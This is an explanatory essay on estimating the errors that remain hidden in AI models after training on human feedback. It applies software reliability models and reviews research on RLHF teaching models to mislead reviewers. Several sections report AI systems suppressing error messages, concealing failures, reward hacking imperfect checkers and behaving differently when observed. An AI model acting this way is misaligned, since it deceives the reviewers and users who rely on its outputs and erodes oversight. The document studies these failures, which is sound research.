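# Estimating the errors that remain in AI models after training on human error detection

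## What a hidden error is and how reviewers' findings become training

A hidden error is a recurring mistake in an AI model's outputs that the people who review those outputs almost never catch. Developers use reviewers' judgements to train the model, so the mistakes reviewers catch become rarer. Training doesn't correct the mistakes they miss in this way, and it can make those mistakes more common if reviewers approve the outputs that contain them. It is hard to estimate how many errors remain from the errors found, because that record includes only errors the reviewers were able to find. Software engineers have worked on a related problem since the late 1960s. They use the history of faults already found in a program to forecast how many are left, which they call reliability growth modelling.

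An *error type* is a recurring pattern of mistake, and it counts once no matter how often it occurs. Its *detection probability* is the chance that a given review catches it when it is present. *Residual errors* are all the error types still in the model after training, including those that reviewers could catch but haven't yet. *Hidden errors* are the residual errors whose detection probability is close to zero for the reviewers in use. Whether an error is hidden depends on the reviewers' skill and time, so a mistake in a tax calculation that a student with three minutes would miss may be obvious to an accountant with an afternoon.

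### From one wrong answer to a training update

The best-known way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good a piece of text is. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part uses scores from automatic checks, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, which can also have gaps.

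Suppose a user asks a model for a program that takes a list of numbers and reports whether any two entries add up to a target. The model writes a program that keeps only one copy of each number. It works on most lists, but for the list 3, 3 and the target 6 it reports that no pair exists. A reviewer with ten minutes to check the program tries the list 1, 2, 3 with the targets 5 and 10, gets the right answer both times, and approves it.

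In a pilot study reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 tests per problem.

Developers commonly turn reviewers' verdicts into scores by asking them to compare answers. Suppose a rival program handles repeated numbers correctly but is harder to read, and reviewers prefer the flawed program in seven comparisons out of ten. The standard (Bradley–Terry) reward model sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. To reproduce the 70%, it has to score the flawed program about 0.85 higher than the correct one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is then updated. The model writes responses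 to a prompt, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The flawed program is rated higher, so the model will write more programs like it. If the reviewers had tried 3, 3 and seen the error, training would have favored the correct program.

When reviewers compare two answers, the one they prefer may still be wrong. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong and reviewers may pick the less bad one. The model can also learn reviewers' habits, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, along with their knowledge.

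A wrong approval also does more damage than a wrong rejection. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains why for an agent whose reviewer is an AI model that judges screenshots. Rewarding a failed attempt reinforces the wrong behaviour, while not rewarding a successful one mainly slows learning.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores: the true quality of an output, the rating from a reviewer with limited time, and the automatic score that replaces that rating in training. In their programming experiment, the automatic score rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This score correlated with reviewers' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as one reviewer's judgements correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with reviewers' judgements at only 0.49. The automatic score therefore reproduced the reviewers' judgements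 well, including their failures to notice errors.

Measuring the true quality of outputs requires *gold labels*, the best available judgements of whether each output is correct. For the reading questions in the same study, three to five people without a time limit had settled the right answers. Doing this for every output would be too much work, so training relies on something that takes less work. But with gold labels for even a sample, one can compute the *miss rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approve, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate.

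Gold labels are less reliable in some fields than the name suggests. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated several qualities of AI answers about mental health. Their agreement on one of these, the handling of boundaries, was 0.087, where 1 is complete agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. A miss rate measured against labels like these would mix oversights with differences of opinion, and further calculation could not separate the two.

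### Errors left, errors met, errors noticed

Software engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) defines a fault as a defect in the design. A failure is the wrong behaviour that results when some input activates the fault. In a trained model, an error type corresponds to a fault, and each wrong output is a failure. So the number of error types left is a different quantity from the rate at which users encounter errors. The rate at which anyone notices errors is a third quantity.

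Take an invented model that gives 100,000 answers a month, each of which a user checks once. Developers train it on the complaints and approvals:

| Error type | Detection probability | Met before | Noticed before | Met after | Noticed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals in sums | 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented references | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Programs that mishandle repeated values | 0.02 | 300 | 6 | 500 | 10 |
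| Programs that fail on empty input | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| Outdated legal rules | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| All | | 900 | 466 | 900 | 114 |

The number of error types has risen from three to four, and users encounter errors exactly as often as before. Noticed errors have fallen by three quarters, so a manager who tracked only complaints would think the model had improved. No reviewer has become worse at the job, but the miss rate has risen from 48% to 87% because the errors they were good at catching are gone.

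How often users encounter errors also depends on what they ask for. An *operational profile* lists the kinds of task people bring to a system and the probability of each. If programming work fell by half, users of the retrained model would encounter 600 errors a month instead of 900, even though the model would still have the same four types of error.

Records from self-driving cars show how much a raw count can mislead. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 and Zoox 58, but Waymo's rate per thousand miles was 0.083 and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. Even this rate omits dangerous driving that nobody interrupted, because it counts only the moments when the car handed over control or the driver took it.

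In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, a fault that its checks had not caught. The company's standard evaluations had looked good, and people in a small user trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The user trial was misleading because the fault pleased the people who were in effect reviewing the model.

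### Reliability growth in software, and where the comparison strains

The original setting is a cycle in which testers run a program until it fails, programmers find and remove the fault, and testing resumes. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates the first mathematical model of this process to 1967. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda followed in the early 1970s with a model for a US Navy data system, which is still the easiest to picture. It assumes a fixed number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and instant repairs that introduce no new faults. With 20 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 hours, testers see a failure about every 5 hours. When 15 of the faults are gone, they wait about 20 hours. A reliability growth model is a curve that uses these lengthening waits to estimate how many faults are left. *Evaluation of a Foundational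 Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) puts the number of such models at more than a hundred.

Even ordinary software doesn't fit the assumptions well. *Reliability Growth* (2015), the National Research Council's study of US defence systems, warns that reliability often fails to rise steadily during development because repairs sometimes add defects. One family of models in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) drops the assumption that a program can become fault-free. In Cusick's account of software in operation, the failure rate jumps with each change.

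The comparison is much weaker for a trained model, because retraining takes the place of repair. A programmer who fixes a fault edits some lines and leaves the rest of the code alone, whereas a training update changes parameters that the model uses for all kinds of answers. Pan and colleagues, who treat retraining as a kind of repair, note that an update which a system retains can damage abilities it had before, and that testers of a system that keeps updating itself no longer have one fixed thing to test. Pai lists a standard assumption that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, but there is little reason to expect this to hold for a retrained model.

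A reward applied in one setting can change a model's behavior in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing number of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward meant for an optional personality, "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Developers applied the reward only to Nerdy, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI's early assessment of the flattery of 2025 was that several changes had combined to produce it, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

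The effects of training can also spread in helpful ways. A reward for handling repeated values might teach the model to check unusual inputs in general, and so remove several error types that no reviewer had listed. The number of error types removed can therefore differ from the number reviewers found.

A fix is also harder to verify. The National Research Council points out that conventional software fails deterministically, meaning that the same inputs give the same result, so a tester can rerun the case that failed. Language models usually draw their answers partly at random, so an error that still appears in 5% of answers to a prompt will be absent from ten answers in a row about 60% of the time. Some errors may also be impossible to remove. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that an AI algorithm can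 contain such intrinsic errors, in which case its reliability would level off below 100% however long testing continued. They cite a 1990 model that allows for this by adding a constant failure rate to a falling one.

A programmer can point to the lines of code that contain a software fault, but an error type in a language model has no such location, so somebody must decide which wrong outputs to count together. When OpenAI's researchers looked beyond goblins and gremlins, they also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate. These could defensibly be counted as six error types or as one ("needless creatures"). A forecast of "six errors remaining" is therefore meaningless without its grouping rule, and a forecaster who changes the rule halfway through can make the count rise or fall at will.

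### What a forecaster has to answer

Someone who must estimate the errors left in a model faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What makes an output wrong, who supplies the gold labels, and which wrong outputs count as the same error type? The rules have to be in place before the counting starts.
2. What will people use the model for, and in what proportions? The answer is the operational profile. It comes with a choice of unit for measuring use, such as answers, tasks or hours.
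3. Which way of detecting errors will stay out of training? Once developers train on a check's results, the model may improve on that check without improving elsewhere. A *held-out check*, which they never use for training, can still measure the difference.
4. How often do these particular reviewers miss an error that is there? One can plant known errors (*seeded errors*) and see how many the reviewers catch, estimate a total from the overlap between independent reviewers (*capture-recapture*), or check a sample of approved outputs against gold labels.
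5. Within one version of the model, do new error types turn up less often per hour of review? If they don't, there is no growth curve to fit.
6. If they do, how many more finds does the curve predict, and how far off have such predictions been in the past?
7. What rate of errors might users still meet, counting the errors that nobody has found?
8. Would another round of review and training change any of these answers enough to be worth its cost?

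## Why removing detected errors changes which errors remain

Suppose that in each round of review, reviewers read a new batch of a model's outputs, and training then removes every error type they caught. Let d be the probability that reviewers catch a given error type in one round. The type survives that round with probability 1 − d, and if d stays the same, it survives t rounds with probability (1 − d)^t.

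When d is 0.2, half of such types are gone after about three rounds. When d is 0.001, it takes almost 700 rounds to remove half of them. Take a model with 1,000 error types: 700 easy ones with d = 0.2, 250 harder ones with d = 0.02, and 50 with d = 0.001, which are hidden errors for these reviewers. On average, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Easy | Harder | Hidden | All left | Hidden share | Finds expected in next round |
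|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 250 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 145 |
| 10 | 75 | 204 | 50 | 329 | 15% | 19 |
| 50 | 0 | 91 | 48 | 139 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0 | 4 | 41 | 45 | 90% | 0.13 |

After 200 rounds, training has removed over 95% of the error types but only 9 of the 50 hidden ones. Reviewers now find something new about once every eight rounds, so the model may look almost error-free even though 45 types remain.

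Using the average detection probability for every error type makes the forecast much worse. The average at the start is 0.145, which would leave fewer than one of the 1,000 types after 50 rounds, but 139 actually remain. If detection probabilities vary widely enough, the failure rate may fall only in inverse proportion to testing time, as Brady, Anderson and Ball showed for software.

An error can have a low d because it is rare or because it is subtle. Suppose each round covers 20 answers. One error occurs in 1 answer in 500, and reviewers catch it half the time. Another occurs in 1 answer in 10, and reviewers catch it 1% of the time. Both have a d of about 0.02, so they should last equally long, but users encounter the second one fifty times as often.

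The formula also assumes that each round is a new chance to catch the error. Suppose one reviewer in fifty would notice that a certain legal rule is outdated, and each round has a single reviewer. If the developer picks a new reviewer at random each time, the error has a 36% chance of surviving 50 rounds. If the same person does all 50, the chance is 98%, and further rounds with that person won't reduce it.

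In the example, the hidden share rose from 5% to 90% while the number of hidden errors fell from 50 to 41. Unequal detection alone can raise the share but not the number, because each class of error either shrinks or stays the same size. The number of hidden errors can rise only if training creates new ones or turns visible errors into hidden ones.

### The pesticide paradox

Software testers noticed long ago that removing the bugs a method finds raises the share of remaining bugs that the method misses. Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), writing that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that the method doesn't work on.

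The name "pesticide paradox" suggests a stronger claim than Beizer made. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a software tester's blog post, points out that in the ecological paradox, spraying can leave more pests than before because it upsets the balance between pests and their predators. Rerunning a test doesn't create new bugs, and Beizer's remark is only about the share of bugs that are subtle.

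Beizer also wrote that test suites wear out because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid the bugs they know about, and that better feedback makes this happen faster. In RLHF, the feedback directly changes the system that writes the answers, so a fixed set of checks will probably wear out quickly.

He did think the software improved. But people then build software that is as complicated as they can manage, and he warned of firms that tested a release more thoroughly than ever and saw it fail worse than any earlier one. Similarly, a developer who sees a model make few errors may give it harder tasks, on which reviewers are less likely to notice mistakes.

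In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects that surfaced only after release with the same number that developers had caught earlier, all from open-source projects in C/C++ and Java. The defects found after release were concentrated in older code that programmers had changed often. In C/C++ they also took more time and more complex changes to fix, while in Java the two groups required more similar effort. The history of the code distinguished the two groups better than its structure did.

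Escaped bugs differ from the ones testers catch, though "subtler" describes only part of the difference. Cotroneo and colleagues also warn that most bug datasets consist mainly of easily detected bugs, which leads people to design testing tools around faults they already catch. Their own dataset reduces this problem but can't remove it, because someone eventually found each of its 7,128 escaped defects.

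### What training can do to an error nobody caught

So far, training has removed the errors that reviewers caught and left everything else alone. Real retraining is less precise, and an undetected error can meet one of three fates:

- **Training removes it along with a visible error that has the same cause.** A model that learns to handle empty lists, for example, may also stop mishandling repeated values.
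- **Training leaves it alone.** This is likely when the error makes no difference to which answer reviewers prefer, because their preferences then push the model neither towards it nor away from it.
- **Training makes it more numerous.** An invented figure can look more precise than an honest range. If reviewers prefer answers with such figures, the model may start to invent dates and quotations as well.

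To add this to the arithmetic, give each fate a probability per round. Let s be the chance that training removes an undetected type through a shared cause, k the chance that it leaves the type alone, and m the chance that it adds one more hidden type of a similar kind. They sum to 1. In each round, the expected number of hidden types is multiplied by

(1 − d)(k + 2m) = (1 − d)(1 − s + m).

When the probabilities are small, the number grows if m is greater than about s + d. In words, training has to add hidden errors faster than shared causes and lucky finds remove them. Here is what 50 rounds do to the 50 hidden types from the example, with invented values of s and m and the two easier classes as before:

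| What training does to hidden errors | s | k | m | Hidden after 50 rounds | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all of them alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 34% |
| Removes some | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 17 | 16% |
| Adds some | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 128 | 58% |
| Removes some and adds some | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 48 | 34% |

The share of errors that are hidden rises from 5% in every row, even where the number of hidden errors falls by two-thirds. So a developer who learns that most of the remaining errors are hidden can't conclude that training is producing them.

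Training can also turn visible errors into hidden ones, if the model learns to conceal a mistake instead of avoiding it. Even a small rate of concealment could matter a lot, because training acts on so many visible errors. In the original example, 50 rounds of training remove about 859 errors of the easier types and only two or three hidden ones. If the model had concealed 0.3% of those 859 errors instead of unlearning them, the number of hidden errors would stay at about 50. If it had concealed 2%, the number would rise to about 64. The review record would look almost the same either way, since reviewers stop seeing an error whether the model has unlearned it or concealed it.

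There is some evidence that corrections spread. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers penalised hacking that they detected during training, then tested the model on two sets of programming problems from outside the training task. As they raised the penalty, the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other. This only partly supports the first fate, because the penalty depended on information about the true score or about which attempts were hacks, and reviewers don't have that information for the errors they miss.

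*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on known bad behaviours did not prevent hacking in models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed (78.48% before retraining, 78.61% after). Continuing to look for bad behaviours throughout training and adding penalties for them worked better, but this method can only detect behaviours that the model has already shown.

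Whether training reinforces a mistake probably depends on how consistently reviewers miss it. A model that learns from a weaker teacher avoids some of the teacher's errors, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) notes, but it is more likely to learn the systematic ones. If tired reviewers occasionally overlook a wrong total, the model has little pattern to learn. But if reviewers reliably prefer flattery, "flatter the user" is a simple rule that predicts many of their judgements.

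### Fixing problems and hiding them

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that training on human feedback selects for the problems people overlook. He imagines a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard looks better but customers' experience stays the same. Over time the product probably gets worse, because nobody sees the problems that need fixing.

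Wentworth considers RLHF the same kind of scheme. One of his examples is a robot hand that was being trained to grasp a ball but learned to hold itself in front of the ball, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. He accepts that RLHF will fix some problems in the short term, but expects it to make the others much harder to see, which breaks the usual cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He stresses that this doesn't require a very capable model, because people systematically overlook some problems and training will favour those in any model.

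The executive's developers turn visible errors into hidden ones, which increases the number of hidden errors as well as their share of the total. They do this because silencing an error message is easier than repairing the fault behind it. If repairs were just as easy, the developers would make many of them to earn the bonus. The effect should therefore be worst on tasks where a correct answer is hard to produce and a convincing one is easy.

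Wentworth considers the objection that companies create incentives like this all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems, which often come out only after a disaster, and that the disasters so far haven't been big enough to kill everyone.

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called the argument "structurally invalid" because it assumes that the cycle of design and correction either works or fails. Ngo wrote that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that it is bound to look terrible if one assumes from the start that the fixes can't make the difference. Ngo suggested treating how well the cycle works as a continuous scale, with RLHF improving it up to some point.

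Wentworth replied that the easy fixes will happen anyway, because customers complain and engineers collect the bad cases and train the model to avoid them. He argued that more research on RLHF would help only if this ordinary work fell just short of what was needed, which he thought very unlikely. Ngo thought research was more likely to help, because it might extend RLHF to harder problems or reveal its failures early enough for people to develop something better. They didn't resolve the disagreement. Wentworth put the probability that the cycle fails for human-level AI close to 1, and Ngo didn't think his kind of argument could justify that much confidence.

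That dispute is mostly about which research is worth doing. Ngo's description is more useful for estimating remaining errors, because the same round of training can fix some errors and hide others, and the estimate depends on how much of each happens. Wentworth gives a good reason to expect some hiding, but no way to tell how much.

### When reviewers see only part of what happened

The robot hand fooled people because they saw it from one angle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their theory, an AI agent acts, and reviewers see only a partial record of what it did, such as a log file. They judge the record by the average value of the behaviours that could have produced it, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This average is the apparent value of what the agent did, which may differ from the true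 value. Ordinary RLHF treats the reviewers as if they had seen everything, so it trains the agent to maximise apparent value.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −2. A failure with the message suppressed is worth −3, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. When the log contains no message about the installation, the reviewers think there is a 20% chance of a concealed failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so they value that log at 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6.

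| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and lets errors show | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−3) = 0.5 | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−0.6) = 1.7 |

RLHF will teach this agent to suppress errors. Suppressing them would stop being worthwhile only if the reviewers put the chance of a concealed failure above two-thirds, because a log with no error message would then look worse to them than one with an error message. Lang and colleagues derived a threshold of this kind for their own version, and when they simulated the training, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

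Their main theorem covers the general case. Where the reviewers value an outcome too highly, the difference is an *overestimation error*, and where they value it too little, it is an *underestimation error*. On average,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

Suppose RLHF has trained an agent to look as good as possible, but it isn't the best possible agent, and the best possible agent doesn't look as good. The trained agent then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best agent, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its reviewers must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The researchers call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call the decrease in underestimation *overjustification* when, as here, the agent achieves it at the expense of its actual work.

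Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates the difference in Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. As a child, Emmons had to clean the house but wanted to go out and play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would have been deceptive inflation. Overjustification would have been carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, would see him working. An agent can meet either definition without intending anything or understanding what its reviewers believe, because it can arrive at the behaviour by trial and error.

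The theorem is of limited use to a forecaster. It compares the trained agent with an ideal one, so it doesn't establish whether the agent had fewer hidden errors before training. An agent that only overjustifies also satisfies the theorem, though its fault may be visible to reviewers. The proof also assumes unlimited feedback and an agent that pleases its reviewers as well as possible, conditions that real training only approaches. The researchers expect problems at least as bad with real reviewers, who choose less sensibly than the reviewers in their model.

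In their model, the problem comes from reviewers' mistaken beliefs about the agent. If reviewers knew exactly how the agent behaves in every situation, including how often it conceals failures, their judgements would be right on average even if they observed nothing. Such complete knowledge is unrealistic, but the result suggests that telling reviewers how often an AI model conceals failures would improve their feedback.

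Developers might also correct for what the reviewers believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores this for the robot hand. If reviewers thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval should count in favour of grasping, not in favour of what the hand really did. Lang and colleagues tried a correction of this kind with simulated reviewers, whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in four settings. The corrected version found it in three of them, but Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

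More feedback can't correct the remaining failure, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Comparing logs therefore can't teach the agent that suppressing the messages is worse.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes a similar argument about rules. An agent that always follows a rule and one that follows it only when somebody would notice a violation produce the same training record. The paper cites a case in which training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. Either kind of agent could produce that drop if it could tell when it was being observed. Models can do this to some extent. The best one scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92.

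## Whether trained language models show the effect

To find out whether training leaves a real model's errors concentrated in what reviewers miss, researchers need to measure both the model's accuracy against gold labels and the reviewers' miss rate, before and after training. The approval rate isn't enough because it rises whether the model improves or its mistakes become harder to see.

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of a model's right answers. With invented numbers, two kinds of training might look like this:

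| Per 100 answers | Right | Wrong | Miss rate | Wrong but approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 30% | 12 | 66 |
| After training that removes mostly visible errors | 80 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 82 |
| After training that disguises errors | 60 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 74 |

The miss rate rises to 50% in both cases, so reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors. But the number of wrong answers that get past reviewers falls slightly in one case and almost doubles in the other. These are counts of wrong outputs, not of error types.

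### An experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues took both measurements. In their reading task, a model saw a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. They trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, first to imitate good examples and then by reinforcement learning.

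They ran the reading task with two different reward models. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task. The other was more general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the reward was the automatic score described earlier, given when a program passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, reviewed the answers in the reading task. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 reviewers for reading and 20 for programming and dropped the careless or inaccurate ones, so less carefully selected reviewers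 might do worse. Reviewers judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether a model had written them before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
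| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts every wrong verdict, including rejections of right answers. The reviewers' rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy barely changed. The researchers calculated the miss rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it can't have risen just because the trained model got the easier questions right. The result looks like the bottom row of the invented table.

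The reviewers worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the experiment, so the rise wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

The reviewers' notes suggest why they accepted wrong programs. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one case, only the trained model's program fooled the reviewer, although it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which led reviewers to rely on tests instead of reading it. And it made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. If training removes these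 mistakes but leaves a deeper fault, reviewers lose an easy sign that the program is wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with gold labels as the reward and had people review the answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy went up, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in the miss rate.

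They then tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3% (50% is chance) at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately built to write them, but it did little better than chance on the models from this study. A detector that catches planted faults may therefore be useless against faults that arise in training.

### What the re-examination changed

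In 2025, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll went through the study's code, which they had planned to build on. When they reran the reading experiment, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

They traced this to missing information. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, which for most questions removed the part that contained the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story. The model could therefore do little but guess and argue well, and the reward model could judge little except how good the argument was. The published paper mentions neither restriction.

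The three then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The human study wasn't repeated with the repaired model, so its miss rate is unknown. If the miss rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, reviewers would have approved about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers before training and 20 after, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers after training. The original figures give about 22 before and 35 after. In the repaired experiment, training would have increased the number of wrong answers approved only if the miss rate had risen above about 85%.

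The repair changed several things at once, so it's hard to say what caused the original result. When the re-examiners cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains a lot of the lost accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain the whole original pattern, although their summary claims it does.

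The original researchers replied that cutting texts is common, since many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They still regard the result as unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as such. Their defence of the reward model is only partly convincing, because the human reviewers had three minutes with the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

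The programming experiment has held up better. Its code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The researchers who re-examined it didn't retrain the model, but they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

Human reviewers approved the trained models' wrong outputs more often in all three versions of the experiment, and nobody has challenged those measurements. They are good evidence that training can produce hidden errors when the reward carries little information about the truth, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-run training process. The claim that accuracy doesn't improve looks like a product of the setup, at least for reading. Comparable before-and-after measurements with human reviewers on newer models are hard to find.

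### When false approvals reverse learning

There is more evidence about automatic checkers, such as test suites, answer keys and AI judges, than about human reviewers. Researchers can control exactly which wrong outputs an automatic checker approves, which they can't do with people. The results may not carry over to human reviewers, whose mistakes are less regular than a program's.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much checker error training can tolerate. They studied a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. They define

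J = (share of right answers approved) − (miss rate).

If p is the share of answers that are wrong, it changes over training at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything on the right except J is positive when the model gets some answers right and some wrong, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and errors in checking only slow this down. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker. If J is zero, nothing improves, and below zero the model gets steadily worse. In the researchers' experiments with a small model learning to program, accuracy did rise or fall according to the sign of J.

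Training can therefore still work when the checker misses many errors, as long as it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports a test of this with randomly added errors.

In this 2026 paper, the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs. Raising its miss rate from 5% to 50% lowered the model's best score only from 0.892 to 0.878, though each setting had a single run.

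The theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of approval. Hidden errors break that assumption. Take an invented model with two kinds of error:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong totals | 25% | 10% |
| Invented figures | 15% | 90% |

The miss rate starts at 40%, so J is 0.4 and training should improve accuracy. It does at first, because wrong totals disappear quickly. But the checker approves invented figures even more often than right answers, so these errors become more common. Once they are the only errors left, the miss rate is 90% and J is −0.1, even though the checker's standards haven't changed. If the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its approval rate minus the average approval rate, accuracy rises from 60% to about 72% and then falls.

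J may already have turned negative for some human reviewers in the reading task. If half the answers were right, the figures for the task-specific reward model imply that reviewers approved 55% of right answers before training and 48% after it. J would then have fallen from about 0.14 to −0.17, and further training on these reviewers' verdicts would favour wrong answers. These estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues measured the miss rate on only some of the questions and counted "unsure" as a rejection.

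In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn to trigger a checker's mistakes. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the checker a different flaw in each run. In one run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its miss rate reached nearly 100% by about the 50th training step, after which the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

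Other checkers approved any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and usually still did the sum correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

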